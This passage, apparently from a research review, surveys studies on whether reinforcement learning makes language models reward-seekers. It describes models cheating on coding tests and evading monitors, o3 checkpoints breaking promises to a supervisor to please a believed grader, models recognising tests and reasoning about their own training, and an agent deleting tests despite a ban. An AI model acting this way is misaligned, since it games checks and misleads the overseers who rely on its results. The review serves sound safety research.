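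A second experiment used coding environments where the model could cheat. On held-out programming tasks that no honest solution can pass, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The character-trained models learned to cheat too, and monitoring models caught a smaller share of their hacks. The reasons the constitution gave for its rules hardly mattered, since models with bare rules, rules assigned by the constitution and rules derived from American interests all learned to cheat.

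Some of the trained character survived. After the coding training, the character-trained models still cheated less than the original on short writing tasks with an exploitable grading rule, such as a thank-you note graded by counting grateful phrases. After the training on harmful requests, their lying on a separate test barely rose compared with the original model's. Rule-breaking spread mainly to tasks similar to the rewarded ones. A single strong desire for reward would have shown up on the writing tasks too, so the pattern looks more like a collection of separate habits.

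### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model could cheat for many reasons. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for one of them, reward-seeking, by changing a model's beliefs while keeping its situation the same. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A model that follows its developers should behave the same whatever it believes the grader rewards.

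The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implied the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. They taught the models these beliefs through training because a model that reads a strange claim about its grader in its instructions may disbelieve it or realise it is being tested.

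Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests models for deception, did this work with OpenAI, which supplied checkpoints from the reinforcement learning run for its o3 model. That run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| o3 checkpoint | Breaks the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
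| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each figure comes from about 300 trials, so even the early gap is roughly four standard errors from zero. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to the 87 per cent before it read any documents, so it was already behaving as if graders reward finishing the task. Learning that the grader prefers honesty made it keep its promises.

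Højmark and colleagues checked whether the model simply absorbed invented documents more readily late in training, using harmless matters of coding style. In some comparisons, the documents gave the grader and another party conflicting preferences. In others, the conflict was between two parties other than the grader. Averaged over fourteen coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose over the run, while results for the comparisons without the grader changed little. Training had therefore increased the weight the model gave to the grader's wishes in particular.

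They also applied the method to versions of gpt-oss-120b. The average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the unmodified model and 86 in one trained to cheat on tests.

This is the best evidence so far that selecting a model for a result can make it want something. The o3 checkpoints, though, came to care about the grader's approval, and they chose it over what the developers wanted when the two differed. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it to protect some other aim, because both behave the same way while a grader is present. Their result therefore strengthens claim (b) by adding a motive but leaves claim (c) open.

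The effect may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the method on Olmo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. Alparslan and colleagues also found their fall in instrumental answers in the Olmo family. Olmo's developers may have trained it too little, or on too narrow a range of tasks, for approval to become a useful goal. The amount of reinforcement learning behind o3 is not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can compare it directly with Olmo's.

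The models' reasoning is a less reliable guide. Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints wrote about their graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts from targeted tests and took an action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so they sometimes took such actions without writing about the grader. Some models also recognised such tests and chose whatever they thought the testers wanted to see. OpenAI calls reasoning about tests and graders metagaming. It reports that by the end of capabilities-focused training, this reasoning had become so elaborate in some scenarios that staff struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

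### Reasoning about its own training

Only one finding here directly concerns consequences beyond the episode. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, read transcripts of ordinary tests of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and noticed that it occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. It considered that its output might become training data and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future. The researchers had not prompted this reasoning, and the tests did not mention training.

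They call it update-aware reasoning. A model that wanted to protect a goal from training would need it to work out which behaviour would leave the goal intact. In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Their best guess, based on reading transcripts, is that the habit grew out of metagaming and reward-seeking during reinforcement learning, which would connect it to outcome reward.

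As evidence for (c), it shows that a model can consider consequences after the episode when deciding what to do. It doesn't show how often this changes what GLM-5.3 does, or whether GLM-5.3 would give up reward for the sake of its successors. Researchers could use the contrastive method to address both questions. They could teach two copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether transcripts become training data, then compare their actions when the model's view of the right answer conflicts with the rewarded one. A model that cares only about the present episode should act the same under both beliefs, provided the grader is the same.

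### Losing the thread on long runs

A model's goal is more dangerous if it lasts for weeks than if it lasts for a moment. Arike and colleagues (2025) tested how well language-model agents keep to a goal by stating it in their instructions and then putting them in an environment that favoured a competing goal. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. Every model drifted to some degree, and drift correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the run.

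Those models are old, and current ones finish much longer jobs, so the distances will have changed. The distinction between knowing a goal and acting on it has held up better. The forum essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes consequence knowledge (whether a model can explain what would happen) from consequence salience (whether that knowledge affects its choice when it acts). After a long effort to overcome an obstacle, a model may keep the knowledge but lose the salience. This matches the behavior of Mythos 5, which attacked real targets although it said, when asked separately, that this would harm people.

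Weak coherence makes patient scheming less likely, because a plan that takes months needs a goal that lasts as long. It is less reassuring about (b). In a long run, the model may lose track of its instructions, including the engineer's ban on deleting tests, which it read only once. Every new report lists the failing tests again, so the goal of making them pass can outlast the ban.

Learned goals can also be unstable during training. One of Golechha and colleagues' 32B runs learned to cheat and then stopped. The evidence on goal drift could point either way for orchestrators. An orchestrator's history grows more slowly than that of an agent doing all the work, because subagents handle most of the detail. But the orchestrator has to restate the goal in each assignment, and any change in the wording passes to subagents that never saw the original.

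### What the comparisons hold fixed

None of these studies varies episode length, the timing of the reward or delegation while holding the rest fixed. They vary other things:

| Study | What differs between the models compared |
|---|---|
| *InstrumentalEval* | Source of reward, along with most other features of the models |
| Alparslan and colleagues | Stage and amount of training |
| Jiao and colleagues | Whether the model had the narrow training |
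| Golechha and colleagues | Whether loopholes existed during training |
| Brown and Young | Which goals came first and second |
| Khursheed and colleagues | Character training before the opposing reward |
| Højmark and colleagues | Amount of reinforcement learning, and beliefs about the grader |

The MONA experiments came closest, since they changed only the optimisation horizon, but their language models delegated nothing.

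The amount of training a model has had is a poor proxy for the length of its training tasks. The o3 checkpoints became more sensitive to the grader as training went on, but either thousands of five-minute episodes or a few month-long ones could have produced that. If any kind of outcome training increases this sensitivity, lengthening an orchestrator's jobs might add nothing to it. Evidence that sensitivity rises faster with longer jobs would support the worry about long horizons. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Applying it to runs that differ in horizon could show whether longer jobs have this effect.

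Such runs are hard to design. Suppose a trainer scores one group of payments orchestrators when the job ends and another after a simulated month of operation. If the two scores always agree, both groups get the same updates, so the jobs have to include repairs that pass on the day and fail later. The second group then learns from better information as well as over a longer span, and either could explain a difference between the groups. A third group could separate the two effects if it were scored on the day by a checker that has a list of the repairs that will fail. The effect of delegation is easier to isolate, because a trainer can give two copies of one model the same jobs, score both on the final result in the same way, and let only one of them delegate to frozen subagents.
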